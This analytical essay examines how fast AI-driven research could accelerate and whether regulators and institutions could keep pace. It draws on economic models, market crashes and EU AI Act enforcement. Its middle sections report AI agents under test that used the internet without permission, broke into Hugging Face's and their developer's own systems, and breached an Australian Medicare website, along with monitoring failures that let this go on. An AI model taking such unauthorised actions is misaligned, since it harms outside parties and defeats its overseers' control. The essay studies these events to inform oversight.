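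He is very sceptical that biology could advance 100 years in one year, yet open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. This makes sense if experiments impose a minimum delay. Suppose every new treatment needs five year-long rounds of experiments, one after another. No project could finish in the first year, however many researchers there were, but a thousand could finish together after five years.

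Clinical trials would delay good drugs less than today's record suggests. Many trials are large and slow because the drug barely works. The number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size, so a trial of a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. Regulators approved COVID vaccines in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. But a trial of a treatment for ageing might still take years unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the result.

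He says himself that the tenfold figure is a guess, and his company sells AI. But the figure could also be too low. A commenter on *Machines of Loving Grace* at the forum LessWrong doubted that anyone could rule out ways around most of these limits, given far more intellectual labour than civilisation has ever spent on one subject.

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) addresses the same question with an economic model that treats research as many tasks. In its main example, slow tasks hold back fast ones as strongly as in Amdahl's law. About a third of research spending goes on equipment, materials and buildings. If these became infinitely productive, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast, and part of that gain would come from spending the money saved on 50% more researchers.

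Taking over the work of human researchers has a much larger effect. If infinitely capable AI also did a quarter of their tasks, progress could be at most four times as fast. At half of their tasks the limit is nine times, and at 90% it is 225 times. A tenfold speedup requires AI to take over slightly more than half of researchers' tasks, which is easier to imagine in mathematics than in drug development. These limits depend on how strongly slow tasks hold back fast ones. Jones takes the strength of this effect from a study of hundreds of research fields, but that study measured differences between people, not machines.

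### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the argument to technology as a whole. They define a century of progress as what the world would achieve in 100 years if the number of researchers kept growing by 4% a year. In their model, that raises productivity about 3.5-fold. Their argument has five steps:

1. AI systems come to do as much research thinking as all human researchers together.
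2. AI research labour then keeps growing much faster than the human kind. Even their conservative scenario has it growing fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.
3. Ideas get harder to find, and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. After allowing for both, a century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to grow roughly 600- to 1,000-fold.
4. Experiments and equipment hold research back further, so the requirement rises by another factor of ten, to 10,000-fold.
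5. Ten-million-fold growth is far more than enough, so a century of progress in a decade is likely.

The margin between supply and the 10,000-fold requirement is smaller than the paper suggests. The paper gives ten-billion-fold growth as the low end for supply, but its own conservative scenario has ten-million-fold growth. In that scenario, supply exceeds the requirement by a factor of a thousand instead of a million.

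The fourth step is the weakest. A factor of ten is enough only if more thinking can keep making up for a shortage of equipment. The table shows how much progress a ten-million-fold increase in thinking would bring in a decade under different assumptions. The first figure is MacAskill and Moorhouse's. The second and third are calculations from formulas in their footnotes, and the last combines their formula with Jones's stronger bottleneck.

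| How thinking and equipment combine | Progress in ten years |
|---|---|
| Only thinking matters | more than 300 years |
| Thinking partly replaces equipment, which stays fixed | about 170 years |
| Each tenfold increase in thinking adds the same amount to the pace | about 70 years, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find |
| Equipment stays fixed and holds thinking back as in Jones's example | less than 20 years |

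In the last case, unlimited thinking would help only about as much as tripling today's research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that their conclusion "no longer seems clear" in the third case.

They have good reasons to reject the last row as a forecast. If equipment were the bottleneck, companies would build more of it, and AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on planning the best experiments and analysing the results. Data from old experiments might also contain discoveries that nobody has had time to look for.

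They also argue that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could make up for slower fields. This argument is less convincing, because the century they use as an illustration includes penicillin, jet aircraft and nuclear power, and a century's worth of advances mostly in software would change the world in a different way. A field's share of the economy can also shrink as the field becomes more productive, as happened with farming, and its further gains then add less to the average.

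### From software to chips to factories

How quickly the stock of equipment can grow affects AI itself, because AI runs on chips. Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, designs better chips, or builds more chips.

| Loop | What has to happen before AI benefits | Time lag | Chance that the loop accelerates on its own | Possible gain in effective compute |
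|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Train a new model | about 3 months | 50% | 10¹² |
| Chip design | Adapt factories and make a stock of new chips | many months | 65% | 10⁶ |
| Chip production | Build new factories | years | 80% | 10⁵ using energy captured on Earth |

The lags get longer because each loop adds physical steps. Better software can go straight into the next training run, and fine-tuning takes even less time. A better chip design doesn't help until a factory has made the chips in quantity, and the company may then still have to train a model on them. Expanding chip production requires building a factory first. If the lags were three months for software, nine months for chip design and three years for chip production, then in two years there would be time for eight rounds of software improvement and two of chip design, while the first new factory would still be under construction.

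AI will probably take over software work first, then chip design, then chip production. AI companies have direct access to their own software work and can generate the data needed to automate it. Chip designers often pass specialised knowledge from master to apprentice, and they need physical tests to find out whether a design works. Building and running a chip factory also requires capable robots.

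The slowest loop is the most likely to keep accelerating, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, whereas software progress depends on new ideas, which get harder to find. In one scenario that Forethought finds plausible, software improves about a thousandfold very quickly, progress then slows, and a longer acceleration begins later as chips catch up. The probabilities are rough and leave out regulation and conflict.

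The same limits apply to industry in general. A high-technology factory usually takes one to three years to build, though Tesla's factory in Shanghai took ten months. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider automated factories that can reproduce themselves in two years. If three quarters of them were always building more factories, their number would double about every two and a half years.

*AI Industrial Takeoff*, a LessWrong post, uses government data on what each industry buys from the others to calculate how fast an economy without human workers could reproduce its own machines. According to another copy of the post, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, this economy could double about every six months with today's production methods if every plant ran nonstop, or about every ten months with realistic downtime.

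Better technology could raise that limit, up to a point. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers a further limit, the time a power source takes to produce as much energy as went into making it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, an economy that runs on such panels cannot reproduce them in less than ten days. Living things come close to this speed. Fruit flies, for example, can double their total mass in under a week.

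### Hanson's economy of fast minds

In *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015), Robin Hanson models an economy run by emulated human brains and thinks its output could double every month, every week or even faster. He explains growth mainly by the number of workers. Today a country can build machines much faster than it can raise and train people, so each extra machine adds less than the last. But factories could make the computers that run emulated workers as fast as they make other machines, so labour and capital would grow together.

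He also argues from history, estimating that the economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people were foragers, every thousand years when they were farmers, and every 15 years in the industrial era. He says another change of the same kind would speed growth up 60- to 250-fold and shorten the doubling time to between a week and a month (quoted in Econlib, 2008). Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months, so the pattern supports somewhat slower growth than he says. Two past transitions are also very little evidence for the size of a third.

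The workers' thinking speed has little to do with this growth. According to a summary of a talk on Hanson's *The Age of Em*, emulations might experience time up to a thousand times as fast as people. If the economy doubled every month, a worker at that speed would live through 83 years between doublings. Growth that looked explosive to people would seem far slower to the workers than our own growth seems to us.

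Hanson also rejects the idea that science would speed up in proportion to the speed of its researchers. *Researcher Returns Diminish*, a post on his blog, describes a claim that a million emulated researchers, each 100 times as good as average and a million times as fast, would make AI research progress a hundred billion times faster than a thousand ordinary researchers do. The multiplication is correct, but the conclusion holds only if progress rises in proportion to research effort.

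### Research or ordinary work?

If production depends so much on the number of workers, research may not be the most valuable use of AI. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues this using American data. Output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Private research contributed about 0.2 percentage points of this and public research perhaps as much again, which together make about a fifth. Investment in more machines and buildings accounted for about half. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so automating ordinary work would replace much more of what they pay for.

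Epoch AI accepts that fully automating research would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but claims that automating everything else would add more. Its estimate for research may be too low, since research improves machines, which is one reason companies buy new ones. Epoch AI replies that even if research caused all the productivity growth that investment does not explain, raising research spending by a given percentage would increase output only half as much as raising labour by the same percentage.

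Its second argument is that AI will automate most ordinary jobs before it can do all of a researcher's work. Epoch AI listed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six can be done with abstract reasoning alone. Only one of the five most important tasks is among those six. The other four involve handling samples, running equipment or managing long projects.

AI research is an exception, because nearly all of it happens on computers. OpenAI's agents already run for more hours than its research staff work, while there has been no comparable change in shops or hospitals. Epoch AI may therefore be right about medicine but wrong about AI research, which matters most for takeoff.

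According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, people who expect software research to come first tend to predict an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, with industry following later. Those who expect chips and robots to matter most predict a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years. Thinking speed matters less in the second case. A shop assistant who thinks 50 times as fast still has to wait for customers, so the cost and number of such workers matter more.

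### How quickly would organisations adopt it?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, expect even broad automation to take decades. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products. Faster research speeds up invention, but adoption depends on how quickly people learn new habits, companies reorganise and rules change, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

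Past technologies fit this view. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, electric lighting and personal computers each took 30 years to reach half of households. Steam engines added only 0.2% a year to productivity for 20 years, then 0.38% a year for the next 20.

80,000 Hours argues that AI workers could spread much faster than earlier technologies because they could fill existing jobs without the same reorganisation. This is plausible for work that people already do remotely. But factory owners could also replace a steam engine with an electric motor, and they gained little until they rearranged the factory around many small motors. Similarly, if one employee becomes 50 times as fast and nobody else does, that employee will spend most of the time saved waiting for colleagues.

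Another reply is that countries that delay would fall behind their competitors. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if one country dropped its slow permit procedures and grew as fast as it could, it would soon have most of the world's industry. This assumes that the country could get the materials and machines it needed, and that others would not copy it or try to stop it.

The evidence from 2026 shows fast adoption but slower gains. At the software company He and colleagues studied, use of AI grew far more than output. People can start using AI almost at once, so the number of users is a poor measure of how much it has changed their work. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but the evidence comes from tools that still need people to direct and check them. AI workers that needed neither might spread differently.

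New organisations may avoid some of the delay because they have less to reorganise. Within one company, AI raised output much more in recent projects than in older ones. If new firms built around AI replace established ones, adoption could happen as fast as those firms can grow. But a new drug company would still have to run the same clinical trials as an old one.

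## How quickly could human institutions fall behind?

An institution keeps pace with a change if it notices the change, decides what to do and acts before the decision is out of date. Slow institutions can manage this when technology is also slow. Suppose a regulator needs two years to notice a new kind of product, write a rule for it and start enforcing the rule. Suppose also that six years after the product appears, it has changed so much that the rule no longer fits. The rule is then useful for four years. If technology moves twice as fast and the regulator works at the same speed as before, the product outgrows the rule after three years, and the rule is useful for only one. At three times the usual pace, the rule takes effect just as it becomes obsolete.

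Something like this happened to the European Union's AI Act while people were still doing nearly all AI research. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, with no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, and legislators added rules for such models during the negotiations. Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that these rules started to apply in 2025, but that the Commission could investigate and fine companies only from 2 August 2026. That was about 5.3 years after the proposal.

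### Years of AI work and years of progress

People who convert such a delay into AI terms often confuse two comparisons, one of which is how much work an AI system could do in the meantime. Between the Commission's proposal and the start of its enforcement powers, one copy with a task speed of 30 could do about 160 years of a person's work, and 50,000 such copies could do about 8 million years.

Technological progress over the same period depends on the progress multiplier, which is usually much lower than the task speed. At a multiplier of 3, AI software would advance as far in 5.3 years as people alone would take it in 16. At a multiplier of 10, it would advance as far as people alone would take it in 53 years. Both figures cover only AI software and assume that the multiplier stays constant, which few takeoff forecasts predict.

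Years of AI work matter most when people and AI systems compete directly. If a regulator takes a year to close a loophole, an AI copy running at 30x has 30 years of working time to look for others. Years of progress matter more for whether a rule still fits what it regulates. A car safety standard goes out of date when cars change, not when an AI system does 160 years of work on something else. For the same reason, the AI Act would not arrive 160 years late in a world with AI workers at 30x.

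The table makes both comparisons for several kinds of decision.

| Process | Typical length | Work by one AI copy at 30x | Progress at a multiplier of 3 | Progress at a multiplier of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order | 3 days | 3 months | 9 days | 1 month |
| Emergency law, as in the 2008 financial crisis | 18 days | 1.5 years | 8 weeks | 6 months |
| Review of a new drug | 1 year | 30 years | 3 years | 10 years |
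| National budget | 1.5 years | 45 years | 4.5 years | 15 years |
| Civil court case, from filing to trial | 3 years | 90 years | 9 years | 30 years |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement powers | 5.3 years | 160 years | 16 years | 53 years |

Except for the AI Act, these are rounded figures for the United States. The year for a drug covers only the standard review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the clinical trials before it usually take much longer. The budget figure covers the time from when federal agencies start planning to when the fiscal year begins, though Congress often has not agreed on the spending by then. Most civil cases end before trial, and those that go to trial may continue for years on appeal.

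The faster forecasts have takeoff lasting about 12 to 18 months. If, on the first day of such a takeoff, an agency requested money to hire AI inspectors, it would get it at about the time takeoff ended. A lawsuit filed that day would come to trial 18 to 24 months after takeoff ended, and a law that took as long as the AI Act would arrive about four years after takeoff ended. Only emergency measures are quick enough for a government to try one, see how it works and try another during takeoff. If the rest of the economy adopts AI slowly, institutions will have more time to deal with its wider effects.

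### From legal powers to enforcement

An institution that gains a power still needs time and staff to use it. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has sole authority to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). It sent its first formal requests to companies on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. Some requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluation of models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

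Three or four weeks is quick, but these requests only gather information before any formal proceedings. The office may also have too few people to do much more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Even if the EU followed that advice, a takeoff of 12 to 18 months could begin and end before the office was fully staffed.

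The EU took more than five years to write the AI Act and gain the powers to enforce it, but less than nine months to amend it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply in August 2026. The postponement was law by the start of August 2026, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The rules now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates. However, moving a deadline is simpler than designing a new system of supervision, and the approaching date gave legislators a reason to hurry.

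### A century of events in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse show what much faster progress would demand of institutions by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. In this scenario, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic bomb test follows in early 1927. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929.

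If the Cuban Missile Crisis had unfolded ten times as fast, it would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. In the real crisis, many of Kennedy's advisers at first favoured bombing the missile sites, and they took most of a week to settle on a naval blockade. At ten times the speed, they would have had about half a day. Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, thought that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

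MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that technology would speed up much more than people and institutions. This gap matters because if everything sped up equally, including people's thoughts and conversations, nobody would notice and history would turn out the same. They therefore offer another version of the experiment, in which technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only one hour and 40 minutes a day. People would have a tenth of the usual time to understand each invention and agree on what to do about it.

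Fixed schedules make it even harder for institutions to keep up. If technology advanced at ten times the usual pace, a president would see 40 years' worth of progress in a four-year term. In a smaller example from 2020, the FDA's advisers met to consider Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who give both examples, suggest this was partly because the agency had to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

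The notice rule probably caused less of the delay than it seems to have. Pfizer announced its first results on 9 November but did not apply for authorisation until 20 November, and the FDA's advisers met on 10 December. The agency's scientists spent those last 20 days analysing the trial data, so they might not have been ready much sooner without the rule. Britain's regulator, which followed a different procedure, authorised the vaccine nine days before the FDA did. That difference mattered a great deal during a pandemic, but it is small compared with the tenfold gap in the thought experiment.

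The waking-hours comparison also assumes that the need for decisions grows as fast as technology. Many inventions need no new law because existing rules on fraud, negligence or product safety cover them. Institutions have also often set the pace of technology. The atomic bomb needed enormous public funding and new factories, and if governments had taken as long as usual to provide them, the bomb could not have arrived ten times sooner. For technologies like this, slow institutions delay the change as well as the response to it. This delay offers less protection in AI research, where a private company can already have the chips, staff and money it needs.

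### Two failures in the stock market

For decades, computers in financial markets have acted faster than their supervisors. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, about 9%, and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Staff of two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the events in a joint report that September.

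At 2:32 that afternoon, an investment fund started an automated programme to sell 75,000 futures contracts, which track the price of leading shares. The fund had earlier taken more than five hours to sell that many, but the programme did it in 20 minutes. Other computers bought the contracts and quickly sold them on to one another. In 14 seconds just after 2:45, high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but together bought only about 200 more than they sold. The exchange's computers then halted trading in these contracts for five seconds, and the price began to recover when trading resumed.

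No person could have noticed the problem, made a decision and acted within those 14 seconds. The exchange kept pace because its staff had decided in advance when to halt trading and had programmed a computer to do it. Market-wide halts did not help because share prices had not fallen far enough to trigger them. Speed was therefore a cause of the failure, although the fund could have prevented much of the damage by setting its programme to take account of price and time.

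The regulators took far longer to respond than the market took to crash. The SEC approved new trading halts for individual shares after five weeks, and the joint report came out after nearly five months. Almost five years after the crash, federal prosecutors charged a trader in London with contributing to it. The regulators still kept pace in the sense that matters here, because markets had not changed enough by June 2010 to make the new halts useless.

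The failure at Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, had more to do with monitoring. On 1 August 2012, its software sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. According to the SEC's order of October 2013, a technician had installed new code on only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, the new instructions set off a function the firm no longer used.

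Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automatic emails about the error, starting roughly an hour and a half before the market opened. The firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them when they arrived. After trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that worked, which increased the losses.

Forty-five minutes is enough time for a person to switch off a server. If someone had read the emails, or if the firm had prepared a way to stop the software, Knight could have avoided most of the loss without anyone acting as fast as its computers. Because the software was so fast, each minute of confusion cost about $10 million.

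### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The table gives the main dates. Its entries for the warnings before July and the events of 19 July come from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
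|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity, and staff on call let the test continue |
| 11 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | OpenAI's agents break into more of OpenAI's own systems |
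| 21 July | OpenAI publicly names its own models as the cause |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

The agents' speed does not explain why OpenAI failed to stop them sooner. The company received its first warning about six weeks before the attack and an automatic alert two weeks before. OpenAI concedes in its report that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. Jake Williams, a security specialist quoted in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, called the episode a control failure.

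The attack itself was also long by human standards. The News International's *New details show how far the OpenAI hack went* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's reconstruction covered four and a half days and about 17,600 actions, or one every 22 seconds on average. One person could not have checked each action at that rate, but a security team did not need to check them all to see that something was wrong.

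The timing of the attack probably delayed its discovery. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the agents moving through its systems over a weekend. The company says it has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day. Agents work through weekends, so an organisation that responds more slowly then gives them extra time, whatever the agents' speed.

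Speed and numbers mattered more after the discovery, when Hugging Face had to work out what the agents had done. Its staff used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days, but they still could not tell who had launched the attack. OpenAI (2026) supplied that information on 21 July, ten days after the attack and five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

It is easy to judge the staff who were on call in June too harshly, because they had to pick out the alert that mattered from many harmless ones without the benefit of hindsight. As companies run more agents, they will probably get more alerts, and judging them all well will take more staff time.

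Public authorities took weeks or months to act. The attack happened 22 days before the EU's enforcement powers began. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August, about six weeks after the attack. By 24 November, the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### The breach of the Medicare portal

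Another incident took much longer to come to light. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November to reconstruct what followed. The dates below are in Australian time.

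| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had recorded it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| Until OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Until the agency's staff read the email | 10 to 11 September | 1 |
| Until they confirmed the weakness in the website | 11 to 15 September | 4 |
| Until the prime minister's office knew | 15 to 19 September | 4 |
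| Until the prime minister told the public | 19 to 24 September | 5 |
| Total | 19 June to 24 September | 97 |

OpenAI may have found the breach somewhat before 12 August, since the documents show only that it had recorded the incident by then. KBIA's early report, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), dated the breach to 18 July, but the released documents and later reports place it in June. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts one day more than the table because it was still 18 June in the United States when the breach happened.

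Of the 97 days, 83 passed before OpenAI told anyone in the Australian government. The 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach were mainly a failure of monitoring, because neither the company nor the Australian authorities noticed the breach when it happened. The volume of AI work may have contributed, since OpenAI found the breach during a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, far too many for people to read. As with the shortage of people to review AI-written code, a company could have this problem even if each agent worked at human speed.

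OpenAI chose to wait the next 29 days. In ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the company attributes the gap to "validating and investigating the facts". Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He said the company had learned that it was better to inform people even with incomplete information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

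The government's own delays had ordinary causes. OpenAI had sent its report to a public inbox for security problems, which staff checked once a day. A weekend then passed before they started to verify the report. The minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, acknowledged that her staff could have handled the inbox better and said that it also received hoaxes. The government was not confident that it understood what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed officials on 22 September.

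The government moved faster after the prime minister's announcement, and immediately set up a task force and a review. It had already closed the website and moved the data by the time it told the public. New AI safety legislation will take longer, and the government plans to introduce it in 2027.

The three-month delay did little harm, because the agent saw no personal records and OpenAI found no sign that it had kept its access. But 97 days is long enough for one copy running at 30x to do eight years of work. At a progress multiplier of 10, AI software would make more than two and a half years of progress in that time, and the agent might be several generations old before the public heard of it.

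### When governments act quickly

Governments have sometimes acted on major problems within days. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The next day, the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG. On 3 October, 18 days after the bankruptcy, President Bush signed a law that provided $700 billion to rescue the financial system, even though the House of Representatives had rejected an earlier version four days before.

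The pandemic led to similarly fast decisions. In March 2020, the British parliament passed a long emergency powers law in six days. The United States adopted an aid package of about $2.2 trillion for households, businesses and hospitals 16 days after the World Health Organization described COVID-19 as a pandemic.

These cases are good evidence that legislatures do not need years to decide. If the EU had dealt with general-purpose models as urgently as Congress dealt with the banks, a multiplier of 10 would have led to six months' worth of progress during the decision instead of 53 years' worth. Estimates based on how long institutions usually take therefore overstate how far they would have to fall behind in a crisis that everyone took seriously.

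However, the 18 days and the 16 days leave out most of the time before governments recognised the problem. A French bank froze three investment funds in August 2007 because it could no longer value their American mortgage assets, more than a year before Lehman failed. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency over the new virus on 30 January 2020, eight weeks before the American package became law. In both cases governments decided quickly only after the damage was obvious. With a multiplier of 10, about a year and a half of progress would happen during eight weeks of hesitation.

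Officials had also done some of the work beforehand. Treasury staff drafted a plan for rescuing the banks in April 2008, five months before they needed it. In March 2020, the Federal Reserve revived lending programmes that it had designed in 2008. A government facing a completely new problem would have less earlier work to draw on.

Fast decisions can also be wrong or go out of date quickly. The Treasury had asked Congress for the $700 billion mainly to buy bad mortgage assets from banks. Eleven days after the law was signed, it announced that it would put money directly into the banks instead, which it could do because the law was broad enough to allow both. In 2020, the speed of emergency business lending made fraud easier. The lending agency's inspector general later estimated that more than $200 billion had gone to potentially fraudulent borrowers, although the agency itself thought the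 figure was much lower.

Emergency procedures work best when emergencies are rare. Suppose a legislature normally faces one problem a year that needs an emergency law, and each law takes 18 days. If such problems came ten times as often, one would arrive about every five weeks, and emergency laws would take up half the legislature's time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a period of very fast progress to bring many decisions that are hard to reverse, on subjects as different as new weapons and the rights of digital minds. Few politicians would know much about all these subjects, and the same leaders would have to divide their attention among the decisions.

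A takeoff might also be harder to notice than a bank failure or a pandemic. Lehman's bankruptcy was public within hours, and hospitals could count their patients. If an AI company's research became ten times as fast, the first evidence would be in its internal experiment records and unreleased models. Even a government that could pass an emergency law in 18 days would first have to learn that the research had sped up enough to need one.

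## Could institutions speed up, or AI be slowed to their pace?

The regulator in the earlier example needs two years to get a rule working, and the product outgrows the rule after six years. A government can shorten the two years, slow the technology down, or start work on the rule before takeoff. The table shows how long the rule would be useful if technology moved at 3 or 10 times its usual pace.

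| Response | Delay before the rule works | Useful life at 3x | Useful life at 10x | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 24 months | none | none | The rule is obsolete on arrival |
| AI does the analysis and drafting | 16 months | 8 months | none | Officials may approve what they cannot check |
| Rule agreed in advance, triggered by monthly reports | 1 month | 23 months | 6 months | False alarms and missed ones |
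| Ordinary process, started two years before takeoff | none | 24 months | 7 months | Officials have to guess what the product will be |
| Progress limited to twice the usual pace | 24 months | 12 months | 12 months | Benefits arrive later, and rivals may catch up |

The second row assumes that the regulator spends 8 of its 24 months on analysis and drafting, which AI working 30 times as fast would finish in about eight days. The other 16 months go to noticing the problem, consulting, voting and hiring inspectors. These steps limit the overall speedup (Amdahl's law), so faster drafting alone achieves nothing at 10 times the usual pace.

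### Letting AI do the analysis

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. AI could help such institutions most with reading and monitoring. Hugging Face's staff used it this way after the July intrusion, and a regulator could use it on companies' incident reports.

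The difficulty comes when people have to act on the results. Suppose an official works 40 hours a week and needs four hours to check a proposal properly. If AI raises the number of proposals from 10 a week to 100, the official can spend 24 minutes on each, decide on 90 without checking them, or make those 90 wait. People at the software company He and colleagues studied faced a milder version of this choice and reviewed a smaller share of the code. Officials in a hurry might also check a smaller share of proposals while formally keeping the final say.

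One reply is that people can keep the authority to decide while AI does the analysis. Ministers already approve budgets and safety standards they could not have worked out themselves. They stay in charge because they set the goals, can ask for a second opinion and can change course if the advice turns out badly.

This works less well when all the advice comes from copies of one model, because they tend to make the same mistakes. It works best when an answer is much easier to check than to produce, as with the Navier–Stokes proof, which a computer could check. Nobody has a similar way to check a forecast of what a new law will do. The reply is therefore more convincing for decisions that a government can easily reverse than for releasing a system that it could not recall.

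In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues recommend finding safe ways to bring AI into policymaking, but say that nobody yet knows how to use AI reliably to oversee other AI. They also suggest buying AI tools that strengthen the checks between branches of government. A legislature with its own AI system, for example, would not have to trust the executive's. But the more of its work a state automates, the fewer people a leader needs to win over to seize power.

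### Rules that take effect by themselves

American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. At 20% they close for the day. They stopped trading four times in March 2020, and nobody had to decide during the panic whether a halt was justified. Stopping the fast process gives people time to think.

A similar rule for AI research would require companies to report some measure of progress each month. If that measure crossed a threshold, they would have to stop certain work until an agency had examined it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposed a milder version in August 2026. Once a company crossed the threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff from the riskiest automated research to other work, such as serving customers, developing new applications,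 or making AI and society safer. Progress might still be much faster than it is today.

Agreeing on the threshold early has a political advantage. People who doubt that research will accelerate can accept a rule that applies only if it does, since they expect it never to take effect.

Finding something to measure is harder for AI than for a stock market, where everyone can see the price. IFP notes that Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a new, higher trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. A trigger based on Anthropic's results might have gone off when one based on Epoch AI's did not.

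According to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, OpenAI published a record in November of how its models' perplexity had improved during pretraining, and proposed using this to pace development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A company can calculate it easily, but further training or better tools can make a model much more useful after pretraining ends. A company that wanted to stay within a perplexity limit could put its effort into those later improvements.

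Chan and colleagues would therefore require companies to report, among other things, the share of research contributions that AI makes and how quickly algorithms become more efficient. They would also ask how companies divide spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. Most of this information exists only inside the companies, so a trigger can't work until a law requires them to report it.

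### A speed limit for AI

Chan and colleagues also consider slowing AI down. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity.

They calculate that if AI did all AI research, and returns to research stayed at the 1.2 to 1.9 that Ho and Whitfill estimated, progress could be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. This assumes that no other bottleneck appears, and they call the evidence on whether compute would be one mixed.

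The paper proposes that governments consider limiting how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period. GovAI's summary of the paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, calls this "a speed limit on capabilities growth". The paper gives no figure for the limit and does not say how to measure capability. It also suggests giving authorities ways to pause particular research in data centres, and keeping some AI researchers on networks with no outside connection. It warns that a badly designed system could let a government slow every company except a favourite.

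The idea already had support inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the ability to slow down, which is a smaller request than an immediate slowdown. IFP notes that the letter gave little specific justification and was vague enough to cover many policies.

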